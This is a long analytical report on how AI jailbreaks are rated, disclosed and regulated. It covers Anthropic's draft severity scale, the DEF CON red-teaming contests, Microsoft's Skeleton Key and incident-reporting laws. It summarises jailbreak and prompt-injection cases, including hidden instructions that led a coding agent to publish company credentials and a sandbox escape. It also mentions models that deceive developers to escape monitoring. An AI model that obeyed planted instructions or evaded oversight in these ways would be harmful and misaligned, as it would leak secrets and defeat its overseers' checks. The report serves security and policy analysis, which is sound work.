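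The outcome may also change what people report. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could become less open with the government. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A partner that has seen a private warning take a product off the market may withhold its next warning, and a competitor may be tempted to exaggerate.

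When the model returned, Anthropic made several commitments to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the clearinghouse. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would help develop a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Separately, it opened its reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks and started drafting the severity scale.

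These commitments would improve how a future report is handled, because technical staff on both sides would look at it early. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic promised only to notify the government "quickly", without setting a deadline. Its announcement also includes no matching promise from the government to show a company the evidence before restricting its model. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions to Congress as a step towards objective, government-wide standards. He also testified that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

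## How is the severity of a jailbreak rated?

When officials and Anthropic argued over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak. Two years earlier, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that each team writing about a jailbreak had to invent its own measure of severity, and that these measures tended to overrate poor answers. Some jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse, so they could get past its refusals and still be of little use to an attacker.

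On 2 July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the attacker gains, and the last two describe how quickly the technique could cause real harm. The point ranges below come from *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

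| Axis | Points | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | 0–2 | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack, such as finding flaws and writing malicious software |
| Ease of weaponization | 0–2 | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting, many retries and manual work | It works on the first or second try with little skill |
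| Discoverability | 0–2 | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a technique gets the middle score for discoverability if a standard red-teaming effort would find it.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much expertise with language models the user needs. A jailbreak that produces an expert-level attack after a week of skilled prompting scores high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those three.

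The points add up to a total between 0 and 10, which determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known prompt that worked instantly for every kind of hacking question would score six points even if it produced only information found in any textbook.

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying factors. This suits risk, which works more like multiplication than addition. A technique that is ten times as useful and reaches ten times as many attackers is roughly a hundred times as dangerous. The stop rule is also consistent with multiplication, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

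Very different jailbreaks can still have the same total. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with one flaw, takes great effort to use and is known only to a trusted tester scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0. One that gives slight help and gets a middling score on everything else also totals 4. A company that publishes a level should therefore publish the four scores with it, just as CVSS entries include their components.

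The calculated level is a minimum. An assessor can raise it if the points understate the danger, for instance because the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with other unfixed ones. The minimum is a sensible restriction on a company that grades its own product, because the company can't lower an embarrassing level after calculating it, although it can still choose low scores on the axes.

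### The same answer at three levels

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free logging library. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it in three situations, and 新智元 gives the levels.

In the first case, an ordinary user gets the model to reveal the Log4Shell flaw almost by accident in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it. This is rated CJS-4. In the second, a red-team specialist gets the same result that month, but needs an elaborate prompt, so the rating is CJS-2. In the third, someone gets the same result today. This is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak provides no gain.

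If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth and at most 8 points in total. The first case could reach 8 with full marks on the other three axes, and it would also qualify for a higher rating as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The specialist's version loses points because the prompt is hard to find and use, and perhaps because the specialist supplied some of the expertise. The baseline, meaning the tools already available to attackers, changes only in the third case.

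The second case also shows how a researcher's decision about disclosure can change the rating. A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and 2 once somebody posts it online. The higher score reflects a real increase in danger, but the lower one could lead a company to put off fixing a serious jailbreak, even though somebody else may have found it independently and told nobody.

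### Scoring the Amazon finding

新智元 applied the scale to Amazon's finding about Fable 5, using only the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic had shown that weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same attack demonstration. It had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". On these facts, the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. 新智元 concluded that Fable 5 had never needed to go offline.

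That result depends on whether the assessor scores Amazon's examples or the technique behind them. The criteria in Anthropic's draft include how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which favours scoring the examples. But they also include what capabilities the jailbreak unblocks, which could favour scoring the technique, since it might unblock more than its finder tried. The table shows three possible readings, with illustrative scores in the last two columns.

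| Axis | Amazon's examples only | Slight gain on harder code | Officials' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 (scoring stops) | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 2 | 2 |
| Result | CJS-0 | 5 points of 10 | 9 points of 10 |

In the middle column, breadth gets one point because the technique worked on several flaws, but only for finding and demonstrating them. Ease also gets one because the wording was simple but the researchers needed "some further manual steps", according to the Atlantic article that Willison quotes. Discoverability gets two because a programmer could easily ask a model to fix code without knowing that this was a jailbreak. An assessor who gave more weight to Amazon's private report might award none, for a total of 3.

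The judgement about capability gain therefore matters far more than the others. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds only one point itself, but the points from the other axes then count too. The published facts support the first column. To justify the middle column, someone would have to show that the same technique finds a flaw that weaker models miss. Nothing public supports the third column.

One reason the draft allows for raising a level is that no fix is likely soon. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model as a defensive tool. Applied literally, this reason would therefore raise a finding's severity because the behaviour looks so much like ordinary work. The stop rule should prevent that, but the draft doesn't explicitly state whether an assessor can raise an Informational finding.

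Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report. A CJS-0 rating would have supported that view but might not have settled the dispute. Officials may have been more worried about what a better jailbreak could get out of the underlying model, and CJS can't measure that risk because it rates a particular jailbreak.

### How other schemes compare

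CJS borrows the idea of a common score from CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. A CVSS base score rates the flaw itself, so it doesn't fall when detection tools improve. Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 because an unpatched server is as vulnerable as it was in 2021. CJS instead rates what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and a model that identifies Log4Shell today adds nothing to them.

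Security teams have also learned to be careful with CVSS. A CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix is no better than choosing at random. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework.

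CJS has similar gaps. None of its four axes covers what the model is connected to, though the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The axes also don't cover whether attackers are already using the technique. Anthropic does consider this when deciding how to respond. It promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It sets no deadlines for the lower levels.

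CNAS proposed four axes on 26 June, a few days before CJS came out. Two of them, "unlocks" and "diffusion", largely overlap with CJS's capability gain and discoverability. CNAS's universality axis extends beyond hacking, so it can distinguish a technique that works only on hacking questions from one that also works on biology. The fourth axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Depth is useful for cases like UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked on single questions within hours but took days to extend to longer tasks by an agent. CJS would record that difference only indirectly.

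CNAS doesn't assign points or explain how to combine its four axes, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about overall severity. It would assign the assessment to government agencies and match the response to the risk, from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access.

Microsoft would probably classify Amazon's finding as a harmful answer, if it classified the finding at all, and so would not rate its severity. Microsoft also asks whether the information is available elsewhere, which is similar to CJS's test of capability gain, but it uses the answer only to help decide whether to investigate.

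### Biological risk

CJS doesn't cover biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI consider the possible harm serious enough to pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty is for universal techniques and its rubric is internal, so outsiders can't compare the severity of two non-universal biology jailbreaks.

The nearest public alternative comes from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many vendors and models a technique affects, how easily it transfers to other subjects, and how closely the answers match the forbidden content. For anthrax, an automated check looks for certain technical content in the answer, which must score at least 70% to qualify for the bounty.

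The programme originally had tests for two subjects related to drugs and chemical weapons, for reproducing *Harry Potter*, and for censorship about Tiananmen Square. In March 2026 it added tests for more subjects, including anthrax. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that the tests were added because a year of reports showed attackers reusing the same technique across drugs, weapons and copyrighted text.

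Counting affected vendors is useful because a jailbreak that works on six companies' models needs six fixes, and CJS doesn't account for this. But 0DIN's score measures how complete an answer looks and doesn't deduct points for information anyone can find in a library. A checklist also can't show that instructions would work. Anthropic could test its claim about Amazon's finding by giving the same code to weaker models, but nobody can safely test whether a novice could follow a recipe for a biological weapon. Publishing a detailed biological rubric could also help attackers see what their answers are missing.

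### A moving baseline

The baseline problem is older than CJS. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question for the industry. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a hacking ability that is advanced today may later become "commonplace defensive practice."

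A moving baseline is right for deciding how urgently to fix one model. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw that every other model can find would inconvenience defenders and barely slow attackers. But ratings made against a moving baseline are a poor measure of whether the world is getting safer. Suppose five companies release models that can all write a new kind of attack once jailbroken. Each company can point to the other four and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers can do much more than they could a year earlier.

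Assessors also need to agree on which tools count as available. A competitor's public model that does the task without a jailbreak clearly counts, as in Anthropic's comparison. It's less clear whether a model counts if it needs its own jailbreak or if only vetted customers can use it. CJS ratings would be easier to check if each came with its date and a list of the tools compared.

### Companies that grade themselves

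Anthropic drafted the scale, applies it to its own models and chooses the tools used for comparison. A low rating also protects its sales and, after June, may help keep its models online. 新智元 says Anthropic both wrote the rules and benefits most from them. Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection, comparing the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system, though it acknowledges that some vendors do this.

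Companies don't always give their own flaws low scores. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant, a higher CVSS score than the US National Vulnerability Database did. A company also has information that outsiders lack, including its logs and the abilities of its unreleased models. The more important difference between CJS and CVSS is that CJS doesn't provide for a second opinion. Both EchoLeak scores are public, so a customer can see where they differ.

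The draft also doesn't explain who decides whether to raise a level, or what happens if the researcher and the company disagree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have found that such disagreements are already common. Researchers who publish through Anthropic's cyber programme could include their own CJS scores, but readers would then have two ratings and nobody to choose between them.

A government assessor would be more independent of the company, but the US government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which also covers AI agents and corrupted training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented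 on the project, as are the NSA and other government bodies, so the companies would keep their influence but lose sole control.

Before choosing a referee, developers could find out how often they would need one. Several teams could independently score the same 20 reports and publish how closely their scores agreed. If most of the disagreement were about capability gain, as in the Amazon case, clearer rules for comparing tools might help more than an appeals process.

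### Narrow findings that add up

A serious attack on a computer network usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving to other machines. An attacker with three narrow jailbreaks, one for each step, may be able to do as much as someone with a single universal jailbreak. An assessor who rated the three separately would give each a low score for breadth.

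CJS allows a higher severity level when a jailbreak combines with other open findings. Only the developer can apply that rule properly, because an outside researcher doesn't know what else people have reported. Even the developer sees only part of the problem if an attacker uses one company's model to find a flaw and another's to exploit it.

A narrow jailbreak that a company leaves unfixed because it was rated Low may become part of a serious combination when somebody later reports another jailbreak. To catch this, companies would need to rescore old findings whenever a new one arrived, which Anthropic's draft permits but does not require.

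### What has happened since July

Anthropic still described CJS as an early draft in late November 2026, but it may already have started using the terms. It used the phrase "critical severity" when reporting its results for Fable 5.1, which matches the name of the top level.

The clearest sign of wider interest came that month, when the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. These criteria closely match three of CJS's four axes. The Forum's proposal has a better chance than Anthropic's draft of becoming a scale that competing developers share, because the Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its drafting partners in June.

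## How do talks and contests at security conferences shape public understanding of jailbreaks?

Journalists learn about many AI flaws at security conferences, especially DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas each August, and Black Hat, a more commercial event in the same week. News stories usually feature single striking successes. Full results can take months to appear, and those from DEF CON's first big AI contest supported a different conclusion from the early stories.

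### The DEF CON contest of 2023

In August 2023 the AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI, ran a public red-teaming contest with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). The White House supported the contest. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House that the contest was the first public assessment of its kind.

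Contestants had 50 minutes at a laptop and picked challenges from a board like the one on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A false claim about a political figure earned 20 points, and bias against a group of people earned 50. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges and 2,244 participants.

Few of the challenges were mainly about jailbreaks. Two asked contestants to get a harmful answer with a known or new trick, which the organisers called "prompt injection" although the user was the attacker. These two accounted for about 8% of the 17,469 conversations. Two other challenges banned such tricks. In many, contestants had to get the model to make a mistake, such as bad arithmetic, an invented landmark or a law that doesn't exist. The most popular challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number.

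The organisers didn't plan to publish their findings until about February 2024, so reporters at the event had little to describe except individual successes. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, an NPR story, opened with a student who had never used AI and took first place by extracting the card number. Another student got detailed advice on spying on someone. The reporter tried and failed to make the chatbots defame Taylor Swift or claim to be human.

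The Associated Press warned readers in a story published by Fortune not to expect quick results, and the experts it quoted were more pessimistic. Tom Bonner of HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, said, "There are no good guardrails." CyberScoop wrote that the contest had "showcased the wide gaps" in the models' safety systems.

### What the judges accepted

The final report came out in 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* summarized it as finding that chatbots were "rather hard to trick" into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into errors. One familiar jailbreaking trick failed in all 580 tries.

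| What contestants tried to get | Share of submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Bad arithmetic | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden card number, or administrator access at an invented company | More than half |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Different treatment of majority and minority groups through overcorrection | 40% |
| A claim that some people are worth less than others | 24% |
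| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

Contestants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so the 76% means that judges agreed with about three-quarters of the claims of bad arithmetic, not that three-quarters of the attempts worked. ITPro Today described 2,702 conversations as the total submitted, but in the organisers' slides this is the number that judges accepted, out of 6,384 submitted. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations, although some contestants may have been experimenting without trying to win.

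The results don't show that the models could resist a serious attacker. Most contestants had less than an hour, while the government testers who later broke leading models often needed several hours. The models also had very different protection, because some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the final report. The published data didn't identify the developers, so readers couldn't tell which models had failed.

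Accounts also differ on which methods worked best. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots mostly resisted well-known role-play tricks, but the summary that OODA Loop reprints lists role play and requests for stories among the successful strategies. Both could be right if the well-known tricks failed but ordinary requests for fiction produced false statements.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions. Her advice is reasonable for ordinary users, who far outnumber attackers. It is less useful for preventing rare but catastrophic misuse, which the contest wasn't designed to measure.

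### Documented flaws in 2024

The organisers changed the rules for the second contest, in August 2024. Contestants attacked one model, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which was protected by a separate safety classifier called WildGuard. They had to show that the system behaved differently from how its model card described it. A model card is a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) counts 495 participants and 200 reports.

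One harmful answer was no longer enough to show that a model fell short of its model card. Suppose the card states that the model will refuse at least 95% of a certain kind of question, which allows for one failure in 20. If a contestant asks 20 questions and gets three harmful answers, the observed failure rate is three times that limit, but a model that refuses 95% of such questions would still give three or more harmful answers about 8% of the time. If the contestant asks 200 questions and gets 30 harmful answers, the failure rate is the same, but the probability of that model giving so many by chance is less than one in a million.

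The contestants, used to ordinary hacking, mostly sent in jailbreaks anyway. Judges returned most submissions at the first check, often because a submission showed a single example of a known weakness. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounties for evidence of a systematic failure. Contestants then produced so many one-off jailbreaks that the judges stopped accepting them for the smaller prize that evening. One security engineer was frustrated by the first rejections and again by the new limit, but kept going and earned $2,350, partly by demonstrating broader failures.

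The judges also discovered that when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the organisers' setup prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly. This unexpectedly permissive setup made jailbreaks easier, so a screenshot from the contest would have looked like evidence against the model even though the setup was partly at fault.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for best single submission. In a first-person account for CSET, Shea-Blymyer describes starting with a jailbreak about biological attacks, which earned a bounty after the judges asked for more statistics. The winning entry showed that, even without a jailbreak, OLMo would readily give legal advice and describe laws that didn't exist. The judges asked for 20 examples instead of the original eight, and the model card gained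 a warning about professional advice.

That change helps honest users but doesn't change the model's behaviour. If a flaw is anything that contradicts the documentation, a developer can also remove flaws by promising less. This works fairly well for legal advice, but it wouldn't work for a jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon, because the attacker would ignore the warning.

CSET (2024) called the second contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the first and considered it a step in the right direction. It was harder to turn into a news story. Goldman (2024), in *World’s biggest hacker fest spotlights AI’s soaring importance*, wrote that the contest aimed to develop a way to write and share bug reports, and quoted the researcher Avijit Ghosh on why small developers' flaws go unreported. The same article retold a comic trick involving a dead grandmother, from a separate talk by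 two Nvidia researchers, which is much easier to remember than the reporting process.

### "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit"

The contest was in the news again in February 2025 because of DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers that DEF CON produced with the University of Chicago. Its first section is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Adam Shostack, a security consultant who wrote the introduction, acknowledged that hackers "delight in shocking language" but said they expect facts to support it.

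Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village and ran both contests, made the main argument. He said that the public can't properly red-team a model when nobody has clearly documented what it is supposed to do. Model cards should provide that documentation, but most don't. The tests reported in model cards look for problems that researchers already know about, and even a large company can't test every possible use.

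Cattell wanted developers to fill these gaps with disclosure programmes adapted to AI. Outsiders would report flaws in the tests as well as in the models, with statistical evidence that a safeguard was too easy to break. Cattell expected developers only to make jailbreaks "expensive and short lived", not impossible. The editors concluded that red teaming still had a place as one part of a process that starts with design and definition.

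Three outlets handled the title differently:

- Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* widened the target from red teaming to all current testing. The summary underneath did include Cattell's complaint about documentation.
- Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, attributed "B.S." to Cattell personally, under a headline that called models "alarmingly easy to attack". The article also reported the call for shared disclosure.
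- Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* left the word out and reported the goal of making breaks expensive. It mistakenly described the CVE catalogue as a system for rating severity, which is the job of CVSS.

The articles were fairer than their headlines, none of which mentioned documentation. Someone who read only Slashdot's headline could reasonably conclude that testing AI was a waste of time, but Cattell wanted more people to do more testing against clearer promises.

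Shostack's appendix on disclosure, which none of the three articles mentioned, complicates Cattell's proposal. Shostack wrote that it was "not clear" whether coordinated disclosure works the same way for AI. An embargo on a Windows flaw protects the many companies that run Windows, but for many AI products a public flaw causes trouble only for the company that operates the system. This argument fits flaws that produce embarrassing answers better than jailbreaks that help someone attack a third party.

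Later criticism was more polite. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) objected to treating red teaming as a search for clever "gotcha" finds, and warned that it becomes performative if nobody tracks and fixes the problems. UChicago Harris (2026), announcing the next Almanack, described global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative" and called for independent bodies to set better ones.

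### Skeleton Key on stage and in print

In May 2024, at Microsoft's Build conference for software developers, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, presented a jailbreak that Microsoft had discovered. The session description, reproduced in *TRAINING* (kurtsh, 2024), listed threats such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, along with Microsoft's defences, but didn't mention jailbreaks.

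The talk was a general one, and Microsoft later wrote that it had covered the jailbreak "briefly", under the name Master Key. In June, Microsoft published a post mainly about the same jailbreak, which it renamed Skeleton Key and presented as a new type of attack.

Russinovich gave the talk during Microsoft's tests of the technique or soon after, and it is unclear whether the company had warned other developers by then. The lack of a warning would matter only if he gave enough detail for someone in the audience to reproduce the technique.

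The post led to more dramatic headlines. TweakTown's *Microsoft confirms existence of 'Skeleton Key' jailbreaking AI to make it evil* suggested that Microsoft was confirming a rumour, although the company had voluntarily announced its own finding. "Evil" also suggests a lasting change in the model, which a jailbreak doesn't make. Tangermann's headline, *One Key to Rule Them All*, borrowed from *The Lord of the Rings*. Microsoft had made such headlines easier to write by choosing a name that implied the technique worked on every model, even though GPT-4 had largely resisted it.

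### Black Hat and DEF CON in August 2026

By 2026 most of the attention had moved from chatbots to AI agents. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) counted 35 of 121 briefings, nearly 29%, as relevant to AI security. The largest group, with ten talks, covered attacks on agents and the software around them. Another nine covered language models as offensive weapons, mostly the use of AI to find or exploit flaws in other technology.

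Jailbreaks featured little in this preview, though one had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 less than two months earlier. Rousseau used the word for only one talk, in which researchers from Ben-Gurion University proposed shareable rules for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections. Other talks fitted the established disclosure process better. One speaker planned to describe a flaw that allowed escape from the protected environment where ChatGPT runs code and could expose other customers' data. Staff from the games company Roblox planned to explain how they had restricted a coding agent after hidden instructions led it to publish company credentials.

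Rousseau published this preview on 28 July, a week before the conference, on the website of Straiker, which sells AI security. Rousseau praised several results as "production-grade" before the speakers had presented them. The count of 35 depends on Rousseau's judgement of what was relevant. The preview is a useful guide to the programme but can't show how well the demonstrations worked or how the audience received them.

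DomainTools, another security company, published its *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026) after the week's conferences. Its author admitted to a "curmudgeonly" first instinct about AI but enjoyed hearing from people who build and use the tools. This impression of the mood offers little evidence about any particular flaw.

### Who gains from each way of telling the story

A jailbreak can look like a harmless stunt. The grandmother trick is funny, and so was much of what people got out of early chatbots. The hacker gets attention, and the journalist gets a story that needs no technical background. Developers may benefit too, because they face little pressure to fix a flaw that people laugh at. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, carried by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Cattell complained that some "AI red teamers" were really doing brand safety work, making it harder to get models to output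 bad things.

Bug bounty companies such as Bugcrowd, which handled the reports at the 2024 contest, have an interest in presenting jailbreaks as product bugs. This framing gives researchers a way to get credit and payment. It can also benefit developers, because it suggests that a jailbreak can be fixed quickly.

Warnings about serious harm help people who want stricter rules and companies that sell protection. Bonner's remark about guardrails was also an argument for buying HiddenLayer's products. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*, a post about the 2023 contest, promoted the company's own software for controlling chatbots. Microsoft's post on Skeleton Key recommended filters that Microsoft sells. A seller may be right about a danger, and often has the best data on it, but has little reason to publicise a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new.

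The claim that safety testing has failed creates demand for a replacement. Shostack, who introduced the "bullshit" report, runs a consultancy in threat modelling, a method of identifying likely attacks during design. The report recommended threat modelling, and Shostack was due to present a version of it for language models at Black Hat in 2026. The argument for planning ahead is still strong, and Shostack's business was publicly known.

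Companies that sell red teaming tend to reach another conclusion. In *DEF CON 33*, a review of the 2025 conference for HackerOne, Bozdemir concluded that continuous testing was "inevitable" and ended with a link to HackerOne's AI red-teaming service. The review also gives a useful account of a talk by researchers Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee, who showed that teams can both call their work red teaming and get completely different results because they choose different attackers to imitate, levels of access and definitions of success.

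### What people came to believe

These sources record what speakers showed and what journalists wrote, but they don't measure what the public believed before or afterwards. Any effect on public understanding is therefore an inference from the coverage.

In the comments under Slashdot's story, one long exchange was about whether a superintelligent machine could escape human control, a subject that the Almanack's section on red teaming doesn't cover. Other commenters discussed the proposal for a CVE-style system, and one argued that most flaws in AI products were familiar types of software bug. People who comment on a technology site are hardly typical of the public, but the exchange shows that a discussion can quickly move away from the original finding.

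Officials may have paid closer attention than the public. President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, tried the 2023 challenges in person, and two months later an executive order required developers of the most advanced models to red-team them and report the results. The contest probably didn't cause that requirement, because the big AI companies had already promised the White House in July that they would allow outside scrutiny of their models.

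The officials involved in the June 2026 confusion over the word "jailbreak" could just as easily have formed their view from Amazon's warning or the NSA's review as from conference headlines.

An experiment could measure the effect of headlines more directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Slashdot's headline, Axios' headline or a short summary of Cattell's argument. They could then ask participants how easily they think a stranger could get dangerous help from a chatbot and whether they think testing makes chatbots safer. Asking again a month later would show whether any differences between the groups lasted.

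## What must companies report by law, and how far are researchers protected?

An AI company that learns of a universal jailbreak in its model usually has no legal duty to tell anybody. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting rules that cover AI models or software in general, but most of these apply only after somebody has been hurt or an attacker has used a flaw. The table shows the main deadlines as of December 2026.

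| Law | Reporting duty starts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
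| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix |

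### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are incidents that lead to death or injury, either through theft of or tampering with model weights or through loss of control of a model. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A jailbreak would normally have to fit the fourth, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

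Under this definition, companies therefore don't have to report a jailbreak that has hurt nobody, however dangerous it is. OpenAI, for example, had no duty to report the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that received evidence like Barton-Cooper's report to xAI about chemical weapons today would not have to tell the state.

Some harmful jailbreaks would fall outside the definition. It covers expert-level assistance from a model with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it covers hacking only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write an attack and then ran it by hand, the developer might not have to report it, even if the damage reached $2 billion.

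The law also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of model behind chatbots. Anthropic's CJS scale considers whether a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, but the law does not.

Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". This spares the state many reports about trivial jailbreaks, though a severity threshold could have done the same. The law still requires a report without harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it has no matching requirement for when a user defeats the developer's controls.

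SB 53 may influence jailbreak disclosure more through its honesty rules. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule by claiming that testers had found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons when it knew of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and state how far outside evaluators took part. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

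Every developer must also publish a way for people to contact it, but a general email address would probably be enough.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't cover warnings to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October probably couldn't rely on this particular protection for a conversation with METR.

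Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of them each year from January 2027, but it will give customers far less information than a software advisory does.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but its definition of a reportable incident is nearly the same. Like California's, it covers the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, so a jailbreak with no known harm wouldn't qualify.

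The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by also covering a critical failure of technical controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the agreed amendments brought it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Victims can't sue under the act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so enforcement depends on state officials.

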